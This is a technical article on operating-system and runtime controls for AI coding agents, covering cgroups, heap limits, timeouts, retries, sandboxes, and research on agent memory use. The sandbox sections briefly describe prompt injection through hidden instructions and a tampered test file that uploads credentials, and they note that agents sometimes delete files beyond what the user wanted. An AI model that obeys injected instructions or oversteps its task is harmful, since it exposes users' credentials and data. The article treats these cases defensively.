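# Operating-system limits, timeouts, retries and circuit breakers for AI systems

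## How operating systems and runtimes limit a program

Operating-system limits, timeouts, retries and circuit breakers are established ways to keep a faulty program from damaging the machine it runs on or the services it calls. Engineers built them for ordinary software, but they also apply to AI systems because a language model affects the world only through ordinary programs. One program runs the model and returns its output, and other programs act on that output. An operator can cap the memory those programs use, the time they run, the files they open and the rate at which they call a server, and these caps hold regardless of what text the model produces.

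These limits are infrastructure controls, which the operating system, language runtime or network enforces regardless of what the model's output means. AI developers also use controls that depend on meaning, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and these fail in different ways from infrastructure controls.

### Processes, the kernel and the agent loop

A process is a running program together with the memory it occupies. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control over the processor, memory and devices. It either carries out the request or returns an error code. Because all these requests pass through the kernel, it can refuse them, delay them or end the process that made them.

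On Linux, one program usually starts another in two steps. The system call `fork` copies the calling process, called the parent, to create a child process. `execve` then replaces the program running in the child. Children inherit most of the limits below, so a limit on one process usually also applies to the programs it starts.

An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that write software. Given the conversation so far, the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The agent framework, the ordinary program around the model, parses the request, forks a process to run the tool, and returns the output to the model, which then produces its next request. Each action carried out this way is called a tool call.

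When a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python library, the model may request the shell command `pytest`, which runs the library's tests. The framework starts a shell, the shell starts pytest, and pytest may start several worker processes to run tests in parallel. The model runs outside all of these processes, usually on the provider's servers if it is a commercial model. The only information it receives about the test run is the text the framework sends back.

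Running tests is a large part of what coding agents do. Zheng and colleagues ran the agent Claude Code on 144 software tasks, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Tests took up 73.3% of the time spent on shell commands with Haiku and 44.5% with GLM. The median task lasted 8.1 minutes, and the models' reasoning took 40–45% of the total time. The rest was spent starting the container (an isolated environment with its own files) and the agent, and running tools, which is ordinary operating-system work subject to ordinary limits.

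### Quantity: per-process limits, cgroups and heap limits

The oldest limits on Linux apply to individual processes. According to GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage*, when a process tries to exceed a limit, either the system call fails or the process receives a signal, depending on the resource. A signal is a notice from the kernel that interrupts a process and, in many cases, ends it. Each limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which is the maximum for the soft one. An ordinary process can set its soft value anywhere up to the hard value. It can also lower the hard value, but cannot raise it again.

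The Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* gives the consequences resource by resource:

- At the limit on address space, requests for more memory fail with the error ENOMEM. The program may handle the error or crash.
- At the soft limit on processor time, the kernel sends a signal that ends the process by default. A program can catch this signal and carry on, in which case the kernel repeats it every second until the hard limit and then sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch.
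- At the limit on file size, the kernel sends a signal, and if the program catches it the write fails.
- At the limit on the number of processes, `fork` fails with the error EAGAIN. This count covers all the processes of one user, and the kernel does not apply it to the root user.

Most of these limits are weak controls on an agent because they apply to each process separately. If pytest starts eight workers under an address-space limit of 1 GiB, the workers can take up to 8 GiB in total. Address space is also a crude measure of memory, since it includes space that a process has reserved but never used. Linux still defines a per-process limit on physical memory, but it stopped having any effect after the early 2.4 kernels.

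A cgroup, short for control group, closes this gap by counting processes together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the reference documentation that kernel developers keep up to date, describes cgroups as a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in its parent's group. If an operator places the agent's shell in a cgroup, pytest and all its workers run in it too, and the limit applies to their combined total. A group cannot override a restriction set above it in the tree. Container software also relies on cgroups.

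Each resource has its own control file, and the operator sets a limit by writing a number into it. Most limits default to "max", which means no limit. The file `memory.max` holds the hard limit on memory. When a cgroup reaches it and the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group (an out-of-memory kill). A softer limit, `memory.high`, slows the group down instead. The file `cpu.max` takes two numbers, an allowance and a period, both in microseconds. The setting "200000 100000" gives the group 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, the equivalent of two processors running continuously. A test suite that needs more runs slower. The file `pids.max` caps the number of processes. Heo explains that this needs a separate cap because a fork bomb, a program that only copies itself, is likely to use up the available process numbers before it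 reaches any memory limit.

Heo describes the tracking of memory as "not completely water-tight", and usage can briefly exceed the hard limit. Memory also stays counted against the group that first used it, even if the process later moves to another group. This tracking is precise enough for stopping a runaway test suite, but might not be for billing customers by the byte.

The third cap on quantity is the heap limit, which applies inside the program and caps the heap, the region of memory where the runtime keeps the program's objects. A runtime is the software that executes programs written in a particular language, such as Node.js for JavaScript or the Java virtual machine for Java. It periodically clears out objects the program no longer needs, which is called garbage collection. In Node.js, the usual setting is `--max-old-space-size`, which limits the part of the heap where long-lived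 objects collect. Node.js' *Command-line API* explains that the runtime spends more time on garbage collection as the heap fills, and recommends a setting of 1,536 MiB on a machine with 2 GiB of memory to leave some for other uses. If garbage collection cannot free enough memory, the program crashes with an out-of-memory error.

Few people set a runtime's heap limit, so the default matters. In Red Hat's Node.js 20 container image, the default is 520 Mi for a 1 Gi container and 2,080 Mi for both 4 Gi and 5 Gi containers (Red Hat, 2025). A JavaScript program in the 5 Gi container can therefore run out of heap while more than half of the container's memory is free. If the heap limit is instead above the cgroup's memory limit, the kernel may kill the process before the heap is full enough to trigger aggressive garbage collection.

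A heap limit covers only the runtime's own objects. A Node.js process also uses memory for buffers and libraries written in other languages, according to the Node.js memory guide. Claude Code's framework runs on Node.js, so a heap limit can stop the framework if the conversation it holds in memory grows too large. The limit doesn't affect pytest, which runs in a separate Python process.

### Time: timeouts, deadlines and watchdogs

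The limit on processor time described above does not stop a test that is waiting for a reply from a dead server. This failure is common, and because waiting uses almost no processor time, the test could run for days under that limit alone. A timeout limits elapsed time instead, by setting the longest time a caller waits for an operation before giving up.

Timeouts are easy to leave out. Tip (2026), in *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code*, starts with a short agent that splits a job into subtasks and calls a language model for each. None of the calls has a timeout, so one hung response holds up the whole batch. Tip found the same omission in Strands, a widely used toolkit for building agents. Strands retried a model call up to six times when the provider throttled it, but set no timeout on the call.

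A deadline is the time by which a whole task must finish, and all its steps share it. Tip shows that the total wait depends on where the programmer puts the limit. If each of three attempts has a one-second limit, the caller can wait three seconds, plus any delay between attempts, whereas if one second covers the entire series, the later attempts get only the time the first one left. An agent needs both a timeout for each attempt and a deadline for the whole task. Suppose the repair task has ten minutes and each test run may take two. Five runs that hang would use up the ten minutes and leave no time for the model, even though each stayed within its timeout. The framework can avoid part of this by giving every step the shorter of its usual timeout and the time left before the deadline.

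When a timeout expires, the caller stops waiting, but the work may continue. Tip's code handles this with a cancellation signal that every layer must pass down to the underlying operation. If a layer drops the signal, the operation keeps running. Similarly, if the framework stops waiting for the shell running the test suite and kills only that shell, pytest's workers can continue in the background, holding memory and writing files. A cgroup allows more thorough cleanup, because writing "1" to its `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and in the groups below it, including any that are still starting.

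A watchdog detects a stalled program when nobody is waiting for its answer. It is a timer that the program must reset at intervals to show progress. If the resets stop, the watchdog restarts the program or shuts it down. It doesn't check whether the work is correct, so a program that is computing the wrong thing can keep resetting it.

### Access: sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and system calls a program can use. The operator writes the rules in advance, and the kernel or the runtime checks each request against them. For the test suite, a reasonable set of rules would allow reading and writing only in the library's own directory and a temporary one, and would block network access. If a test then tries to read the developer's private keys, the system call returns an error, the test fails, and the model receives the error message with the rest of the output.

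Node.js has a permission model in which options such as `--allow-fs-read`, `--allow-net` and `--allow-child-process` let a program read files, use the network and start other programs. The runtime enforces these rules, so they apply only to code that the runtime executes. A Python process started by a Node.js program makes its system calls directly to the kernel, so permission to start other programs is a broad grant. An agent that may run shell commands therefore needs rules that the kernel enforces and that child processes inherit.

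### Repetition: retries, rate limits and circuit breakers

Many failures between programs are brief. A server restarts, or a network link drops for a second, and the same request succeeds on the next try. Sending an operation again after it fails or times out is called a retry. Retries are dangerous when a server is failing because it has too much work, since each retry adds to that work. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* includes among its design aims avoiding "magnifying a small percentage of failures into a complete outage".

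The usual remedy combines two ideas that Brooker (2015), in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, recommended to customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS): callers wait longer after each failure, and they make the length of the wait random. Most of AWS's software kits supported both by May 2023. Vercel, a hosting company, lists several formulas in current use, of which the one called full jitter is

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^n))

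Here base is the upper bound on the first wait, cap is the longest wait allowed, and n is the number of earlier waits. The function random(0, x) picks a number between 0 and x, with every value equally likely.

With a base of 1 second, a cap of 30 seconds and four attempts, the formula works out like this:

| After the failure of | n | base × 2^n | Wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attempt 1 | 0 | 1 s | 0–1 s | 0.5 s |
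| attempt 2 | 1 | 2 s | 0–2 s | 1 s |
| attempt 3 | 2 | 4 s | 0–4 s | 2 s |
| attempt 4 | – | – | none: the caller gives up | – |

The caller waits a total of 3.5 seconds between attempts on average, and never more than 7. The cap does not affect a series this short. It first takes effect at n = 5, where 2^5 is 32, which a caller reaches only after six failures. The attempts also take time. If each has a timeout of 10 seconds, the caller may need 47 seconds to find out that every attempt has failed.

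Randomizing the wait before each retry, known as jitter, helps prevent clients from overloading the server. If a thousand agents lose their connection to a model server at the same instant and each waits exactly one second, they all retry at once and may well overload it again. With jitter, their first retries are spread across that second, at about one per millisecond.

Backoff delays repeated calls but does not limit how many are made, so AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a maximum number of retries or a maximum total time. It also recommends retrying only idempotent operations, which have the same effect when done twice as when done once. Running a test suite is usually idempotent, but not if a test adds a record to a shared database. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's software development kits also draw retries from a quota, so a client whose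 calls keep failing eventually stops repeating them.

A rate limit caps how often a caller may send requests, including first attempts. The service can enforce it by rejecting excess requests, normally with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". A client can also pace its own requests, and the tools in Tip's library do this by keeping a minimum interval between calls or capping how many run at once. Tip's example agent easily exceeds such limits because it sends the requests for all its subtasks at the same time. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a while, then sends a few to test whether it has recovered.

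All of these mechanisms count calls that software repeats, so they miss repeated calls that the model itself requests. If `pytest` fails and the model requests it again, the framework treats the request as a new tool call, and no retry limit or backoff applies unless someone has written one into the loop.

### One test run and the limits along the way

In the example, a limit can act at seven points between the model's request and its next one.

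| Point in the run | Control that can act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The framework sends the conversation to the model | Timeout, retry limit, the provider's rate limit | The framework waits and tries again, or reports an error |
| The framework starts the shell and pytest | Sandbox rules, limit on the number of processes | The new process does not start |
| A test opens a file or a network connection | Sandbox rules | The system call fails, and usually the test does too |
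| The tests take up memory | Address-space limit, cgroup memory limit | The request for memory fails, or the kernel kills a process |
| A test loops or hangs | Limit on processor time, timeout on the tool call | A signal ends the process, or the framework stops waiting |
| The output comes back to the framework | Heap limit | The framework itself may crash |
| The model requests another run | Deadline for the task, cap on the number of tool calls | The loop ends |

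At the middle points, the model gets the consequence only as text, which can be poor evidence of the cause. When SIGKILL ends a command, a Unix shell typically reports exit status 137, which is 128 plus the signal's number, 9. An out-of-memory kill and a framework's SIGKILL of a slow command both produce this status, so the model cannot tell from it alone whether the tests need more memory or more time, or whether its own change to the code caused an endless loop. The kernel counts a cgroup's out-of-memory kills in the group's `memory.events` file, but the model gets that count only if the framework reads the file and includes the count in its reply.

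### Controls that judge meaning

A model-level safeguard works on the content or intent of what a model reads, writes or does. Developers can build it into the model by training the model to refuse certain requests or by altering its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. They can also add a separate classifier, a program that labels input or output text as acceptable or unacceptable. Both approaches depend on interpreting language or code, and the interpretation can be wrong.

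Infrastructure controls only compare an amount with a number or a request with a list, so rewording a prompt cannot change how they apply a limit. But harm and resource use are loosely related. Zheng and colleagues found that commands that looked through files raised memory use by 4.5 MB on average, while the spikes from test runs with Haiku reached 518 MB at the 95th percentile. A command that searches a disk for passwords belongs to the first group, so a sensible memory limit would not stop it and is far more likely to stop a legitimate test suite.

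Access rules come closer to separating malicious actions from harmless ones, but they don't do so reliably. Suppose somebody has tampered with one of the library's test files so that it uploads the developer's credentials. A sandbox without network access blocks the upload, but it also blocks a harmless download of a missing package. If the rules allow a code-hosting site and the upload goes there, the sandbox lets it through. A classifier that reads only the model's tool call also misses the upload, because the command is just `pytest`. To catch it, the classifier would also have to read the test file and recognise that the code uploads credentials.

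The classifier also cannot catch a well-meant test that leaks memory until the machine stops responding. The command and the model's purpose are both unobjectionable, so only measuring the running process reveals the problem. A cgroup works well here, provided that someone has set a suitable memory limit before the run, without knowing which commands the model will choose.

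## Memory limits on coding agents

A coding agent uses little memory for most of a task and then a lot for a second or two, so it is hard to choose a limit in advance. Zheng and colleagues measured this pattern and designed a controller, AgentCgroup, to handle it. Two other research groups have since compared versions of AgentCgroup with their own systems, and those versions did badly both times.

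### How much memory the agents used

Zheng and colleagues ran all their tasks on one machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. GLM-4.7-Flash ran 111 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran 33 of the same tasks, for a total of 144 runs. Each task had its own container with no resource limits. The researchers recorded memory use once a second and logged the start and end of every tool call.

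The agent framework used a steady base of about 185 MB of memory, almost the same with Haiku as with GLM. Tests, package installations and similar commands raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but accounted for 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB. With GLM, the figures were 35.8% and 67.3%.

The most extreme case was a task in pydicom, a library for medical images. Memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB, and returned to about 230 MB within seconds. The fastest growth in the study was about 3 GB per second. True peaks may have been higher, because a burst this short can rise and fall between two readings. The kernel's `memory.peak` file avoids this problem by recording the highest value a cgroup has reached.

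Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, a factor of 20. The name of the tool was a poor predictor of peak memory. For shell commands, peak memory averaged 4 GB in the pydicom task and 291 MB in a task on streamlink, a program for streaming video. The number of conversation rounds was almost unrelated to peak memory, with a correlation below 0.11.

There is much less evidence on variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues repeated only one task, running it three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, a 1.8-fold difference between the slowest and fastest, and produced different code changes. This doesn't show how much memory use varies from run to run.

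They also looked for repeated tests, which they defined as three or more consecutive shell calls with the same test command. They found these in 28 of the 33 Haiku tasks (85%) and 108 of the 111 GLM tasks (97%). The longest series had 56 runs. Repetition took 7.4% of the total time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM, though some of it may be normal rerunning of tests after a change. Memory can build up over a series, by 502 MB in the worst case, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for a later one.

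### What the kernel does at a limit

When a cgroup needs more memory than its limit allows, the kernel first tries to reclaim some. It can drop cached copies of files, which it can read from disk again, or move data to swap, disk space used as an extension of memory. It can't discard the objects a running test has created, so without swap they stay in memory until the program releases them or ends.

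Suppose an operator sets `memory.high` to 1.5 GB and `memory.max` to 2 GB on the agent's container, and the agent then starts a test run whose memory use grows from 185 MB at 3 GB per second.

1. For about 0.4 seconds the group stays under 1.5 GB and the kernel does nothing.
2. Above 1.5 GB, the kernel slows the group's processes and reclaims what it can. Heo explains that crossing this soft limit never leads to an out-of-memory kill, and that usage can go beyond it in extreme conditions.
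3. A monitoring program can use the delay to raise the limit, stop the processes or kill them. Heo recommends `memory.high` for systems that have such a monitor. Without one, the tests may simply run very slowly.
4. If usage reaches 2 GB and the kernel can't bring it down, it kills a process inside the group. It does not kill any process outside the group for this reason.
5. If the operator has set `memory.oom.group` to 1, the kernel kills every process in the group and the groups below it, apart from any that the operator has specifically exempted.

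By default the kernel kills individual processes, which can leave part of a test run still active. If one of eight pytest workers is killed, the other seven keep their memory and the main process may wait for a result that never arrives. Killing the whole cgroup avoids this, but the test run needs its own cgroup, because an agent framework in the same group would be killed too.

Two other files let a monitoring program act directly. Writing "1" to `cgroup.freeze` pauses every process in the group until someone writes "0", and writing "1" to `cgroup.kill` ends them all. A frozen process keeps its memory, so freezing stops its memory use from growing but frees none for other agents.

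| File | When it acts | Effect on processes | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Usage exceeds the value | They run more slowly | The kernel reclaims what it can |
| `memory.max` | Usage reaches the value and reclaim fails | The kernel kills a process | The dead process's memory becomes free |
| `memory.oom.group` | The kernel makes an out-of-memory kill in the group | The whole group dies | All of the group's process memory becomes free |
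| `cgroup.freeze` | A program or operator writes "1" | They stop but stay alive | It stays occupied |
| `cgroup.kill` | A program or operator writes "1" | The whole group dies | All of the group's process memory becomes free |

### Reserving the peak or limiting to the average

A company that runs agents for many customers wants to fit as many as possible on each machine. On a 128 GB host, reserving 4 GB for each agent leaves room for 32. If they all used as much memory as the pydicom task, which averaged 264 MB, they would average about 8.4 GB in total, and 93% of the memory would be idle. The processors would be mostly idle too, because Haiku's agents used 13.2% of one core on average, so 32 of them would need about 4 of the 24 cores.

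In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar waste on a larger server. They recorded agents working on scientific computing tasks and replayed the tool calls, reserving each task's full allowance of processor time and memory. Over six hours, the server used 23% of its processor capacity on average and never more than a fifth of its memory.

With a limit near the average, at 300 MB per agent, the 128 GB host would have room for more than 400 agents, but the kernel would kill the pydicom tests, which need over 13 times that much memory. Zheng and colleagues give three reasons why a kill does more harm to an agent than to an ordinary web service. Starting the container and framework took 31–48% of total task time in their measurements. A kill that reaches the framework also destroys the conversation it holds in memory. Finally, a restarted agent may take a different path and not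 reach the solution it was working toward.

Whether a kill loses the conversation depends on where the operator keeps it. In the AgentCgroup study, Claude Code ran inside the container with its tools. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative in which a controller outside the container keeps the conversation and the list of completed actions. A kill inside the container then loses the running command and anything that existed only in the killed processes, but not the agent's record of its work.

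Cgroups also let operators set memory limits that add up to more than the machine has. With 64 agents at 4 GB each, the limits total 256 GB on a 128 GB host. The frameworks need about 12 GB in total, leaving room for 29 simultaneous bursts as large as pydicom's. Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurred less than 2% of the time, so on average only one or two of the 64 agents would be at their peak.

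This calculation assumes that the bursts are independent, which isn't true when an operator starts many agents on the same task together, as developers do when they train a model by having it attempt a task many times. Zhang and colleagues tested that case by submitting identical tasks at once so that their memory peaks coincided. Without any control, the runs had many out-of-memory failures.

### Effects on what agents accomplish

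The studies above measured recorded or replayed work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how many tasks live agents solved. Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed the container as soon as it used more.

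Under this strict rule, infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail. That share fell to 2.1% with a ceiling of three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no ceiling. Raising the ceiling to three times the recommended amount barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing it entirely reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Overall, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no ceiling than under the strict rule.

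In one task, agents had to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents started by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit, the container ran out before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affected which approaches could succeed.

These experiments changed processor allowances as well as memory, so memory alone may not explain the 6 points. Anthropic also ran a test that varied only memory, with ten attempts at each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points. The effect is small, but these tasks also need less memory than the earlier ones.

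Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. This allows short bursts of memory use without reserving the peak amount all the time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its time, processor and memory limits, and had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### A cgroup for each tool call

AgentCgroup is an attempt by Zheng and colleagues to make memory limits follow bursts in usage. It gives each tool call its own cgroup under the agent's. A single limit on the whole container counts the 185 MB framework and a 2 GB test run together, so when usage passes `memory.high`, the kernel slows the framework along with the tests.

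They do this by replacing the `bash` program in the container with a small wrapper. When the framework starts a shell command, the wrapper creates a new cgroup, moves the command into it, and removes the cgroup when the command ends. It also records the command's peak memory and duration. The framework needs no changes. Heo advises against moving processes between cgroups often, because it is slow and their memory stays charged to the old group. The wrapper moves each command only once, before it has used much memory.

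The second part of the design enforces memory limits inside the kernel using eBPF, a mechanism for loading small, safety-checked programs into a running kernel. When memory runs short, the eBPF program delays memory requests from low-priority tool calls, and if that isn't enough, it freezes those calls. Killing them is the last resort. Zheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitoring program would be too slow, because it needs tens of milliseconds to receive a warning and change a limit, by which time the burst may be over or the kernel may already have intervened.

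The paper's figures make this argument less convincing. A burst lasts one or two seconds and, at 3 GB per second, grows by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. A monitoring program that reacts within that time could often contain the burst if the operator left a few hundred megabytes between the soft and hard limits. Kernel enforcement is more useful when the host has no such margin.

The third part lets the agent declare how much memory a tool call needs. Before the call, the agent can set an environment variable to "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file, and the wrapper sets the soft limit to match. If the kernel kills the command or slows it beyond recovery, the wrapper adds a message to the output with the peak memory and a suggestion to try something smaller. This gives the model the reason for the failure, which isn't clear from exit status 137 alone. The agent can't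 exceed the limit on its whole cgroup, whatever it declares, but always declaring "high" would defeat the purpose.

### How well AgentCgroup worked

Zheng and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. They replayed the memory use of three recorded runs at 50 times normal speed on a machine with 16 GB. The high-priority run peaked at 421 MB and the two low-priority runs at 406 MB each. The three peaks add up to 1,233 MB.

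With 1,100 MB available, the kernel killed one of the low-priority runs without AgentCgroup. With AgentCgroup, all three runs finished, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 MB available, AgentCgroup reduced the high-priority run's P95 latency, the time within which 95% of its memory requests completed, by 29%, from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds. Total completion time fell by only 1.1%.

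The test involved no live model, so it couldn't show whether agents declare their needs accurately or choose lighter commands after a warning. The kernel functions that AgentCgroup uses to delay memory requests were still patches under review. The measurements of agent behavior are broader but come from one machine, one agent framework, one benchmark and two models.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentCgroup under much heavier load, submitting about 72 tasks within ten seconds to a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GiB of memory. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the batch took 293.4 minutes with AgentCgroup, 43.4 minutes with no control, and 7.9 minutes with their own system, TenonAgent. On SWE-bench, the times were 120.6 minutes with AgentCgroup and 21.3 minutes with TenonAgent.

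TenonAgent attributes AgentCgroup's result to time spent waiting. A slowed or frozen agent still occupies its memory, so on a full machine it can hold up agents waiting for that memory. TenonAgent shuts down idle containers when it can safely rebuild them, which frees their memory while the agent waits for the model. It also predicts how much memory each action will need and delays actions that won't fit.

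The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system. The replayed agents also followed fixed sequences of actions, so they could not respond to AgentCgroup's messages by trying something smaller. But the uncontrolled runs replayed the same actions in about a seventh of the time.

TenonAgent's predictions support the claim by Zheng and colleagues that past use is a poor guide to an agent's memory needs, but they also show that knowing the agent's next command helps considerably. A predictor that used only the previous action's memory identified 48.8% of the actions that needed more than 1,024 MiB. One that combined the task's history with the content of the next action identified 82.9%, though about a quarter of its warnings were false.

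Li and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage. In their tests, AgentCgroup completed about as many tool calls per hour as a system that admitted new agents until the host was full and then did not intervene. They could not create a separate cgroup for each tool call, so they applied the controls to each agent's whole container. They also simulated the agent's response to a warning by raising its declared need after the agent had been slowed for 30 seconds. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the full design.

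Li and colleagues found that slowing agents down can distort the tests they run, which memory figures don't show. Agents assigned to make programs faster choose between versions by timing them, and may pick the wrong one if another agent's burst slows the test. When the researchers scored the same finished programs again on an overloaded host, the scores changed by 77% on average, compared with 4% with TideSand. TideSand holds back the model's reply until the host has room, so the delay comes before the command starts and the command then runs at nearly full speed.

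### Heap limits inside a container

When a program has both a heap limit and a container limit, the way it fails depends on which one it reaches first.

A Node.js program with a 1.5 GiB heap limit might keep collecting data in a container with a 2 GiB hard limit. If the program no longer needs most of the data, garbage collection frees enough space for it to continue. If it still needs the data, Node.js prints a heap error and aborts, usually with exit status 134. Other processes in the container keep running, and the error message makes the cause clear.

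If Node.js has a heap limit of 4 GiB in a container limited to 2 GiB, the kernel kills the process when the container reaches 2 GiB, with the heap at most half full. A thorough garbage collection may have freed enough space, but the kernel can't distinguish objects the program needs from those it has finished with. Node.js prints no error message, and the program has no chance to save its data.

If the heap limit and the container limit are both 2 GiB, the container reaches its limit first, because memory outside the heap also counts toward the container's total.

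The Java virtual machine (JVM) works similarly but has a more conservative default. It normally lets the heap use up to a quarter of the available memory, which recent versions determine from the container's hard limit. The heap can therefore grow to 1 GiB in a 4 GiB container, while in a container without a limit, like those in the AgentCgroup study, it can grow to about 32 GB on a 128 GB host. Operators can set the maximum size directly with `-Xmx` or change the share with `-XX:MaxRAMPercentage`.

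When a Java program reaches its heap limit, the JVM throws an `OutOfMemoryError` in the thread that requested memory. The program can catch the error, and its other threads may continue, so a Java service can stay up in a damaged state where a Node.js program would have exited. The JVM also needs memory outside the heap for compiled code, class metadata and thread stacks. An operator who sets `-Xmx` to the container's full memory limit can therefore expect the kernel to kill the process before the heap is full.

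The framework's heap limit does not apply to child processes, even Node.js ones, because each process has its own memory. Operators can pass settings to children through the environment variables `NODE_OPTIONS` and `JAVA_TOOL_OPTIONS`, but the full limit then applies to each child separately. Eight Node.js test workers with a limit of 1.5 GiB each can use 12 GiB of heap. Eight JVMs, each limited to a quarter of the container's memory, have a combined limit of twice what the container has.

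A heap limit on the framework would have had almost no effect on the bursts Zheng and colleagues recorded, because they came mostly from programs the framework started. The container's limit has to cover those programs, and the heap limits have to leave room for them. For example, an operator with a 4 GiB container could allow the framework 0.5 GiB of heap and two test JVMs 1 GiB each. If each of the three needs another 0.25 GiB outside its heap, they use at most 3.25 GiB, which leaves 0.75 GiB for the shell, compilers and cached files.

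### Limits on GPU memory

GPU memory matters when an agent tests code that runs on a graphics card, or when the model runs on the same machine as the agent. The ordinary limits don't cover a card's own memory. `memory.max` counts the system memory programs use, cached files, kernel data and network buffers. In *cgroup/dmem*, Chanudet (2026) proposed letting administrators count device memory toward this limit too.

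Linux added a separate cgroup controller for device memory, called dmem, in a set of graphics changes in January 2025 (*History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst*). An operator writes a limit in bytes to `dmem.max` for each memory region of each device. Heo's documentation gives the example of a 1 GiB limit on a card with about 7.9 GiB of memory. The files `dmem.min` and `dmem.low` protect a group's share from other groups.

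For the controller to work, the device's driver must register its memory regions and check with the controller before each allocation, according to *kernel/cgroup*, the change that introduced it. At the limit, the controller refuses the allocation, and the program may be able to handle the failure. The documentation lists no `dmem.high`, so there is no soft limit that slows a program down first. Kernel developers proposed one in May 2026 with AI workloads in mind.

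Lowering a limit during a run can also fail without any error. Hellström (2026), in *Add reclaim to the dmem cgroup controller*, reported that this happened when an operator set a maximum below current usage, so the operator could believe the new limit was in force when it wasn't. His July 2026 patches make the kernel try to free device memory first and return an error if it can't free enough. They cover two drivers, amdgpu for AMD cards and xe for Intel cards.

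NVIDIA's proprietary kernel modules do not support dmem, so operators can't use it on many of the servers that run AI models. On those machines they can use the cgroup device controller, which allows or refuses access to a device file. It can block an agent's tools from using the GPU, but it can't limit them to a fixed share of GPU memory.

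## Sandboxes for coding agents

The device controller allows or blocks a program's access to a device, and sandboxes apply the same kind of rule to files, network addresses and system calls. Two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, include sandboxes for developers' own machines, which also hold private keys, passwords and unrelated projects.

An agent can do damage by going further than the user wanted, for example by deleting files that seemed to be in the way. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). A sandbox enforces the same rules in both cases.

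### How the operating system enforces the rules

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command inside new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that all processes normally share. With a separate mount namespace, bubblewrap can make most of the file system read-only for the command and leave a few directories writable. A separate network namespace cuts the command off from the machine's network.

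A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs whenever a process makes a system call. It allows or rejects the call based on the call's number and arguments. It can't check a file name, because the argument is only the memory address where the name begins, so the sandbox uses a mount namespace to limit file access. Child processes inherit both the namespaces and the filter.

macOS has no equivalent of Linux namespaces. There, both products use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. The agent framework supplies a profile of rules, and the kernel checks the command's file and network operations against it.

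Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), an independent guide, describes how Codex sets this up on Linux. Codex mounts the whole file system read-only and then adds writable mounts for the workspace. It also configures bubblewrap to kill the sandboxed processes if Codex exits unexpectedly, so a crash doesn't leave test workers running.

### What each sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can then write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds. They can still read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, because Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to block. Users can block or mask a credential. With masking, the command gets a placeholder, and the real value replaces it only in requests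 to approved hosts.

Sandboxed commands reach the network through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays their connections. The proxy compares each requested hostname with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host.

Codex's sandbox is on by default and blocks commands from accessing the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the user turns network access on, it is unrestricted unless they also turn on Codex's proxy, which limits access using a list of domains.

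| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off | On |
| Writable by default | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, which includes temporary directories |
| Network | Proxy, with an allowlist that starts empty | None |
| Seccomp filter on Linux | Optional; blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on one machine | Used by default |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |
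| Outside the sandbox | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | Web search, calls to apps and MCP tools |

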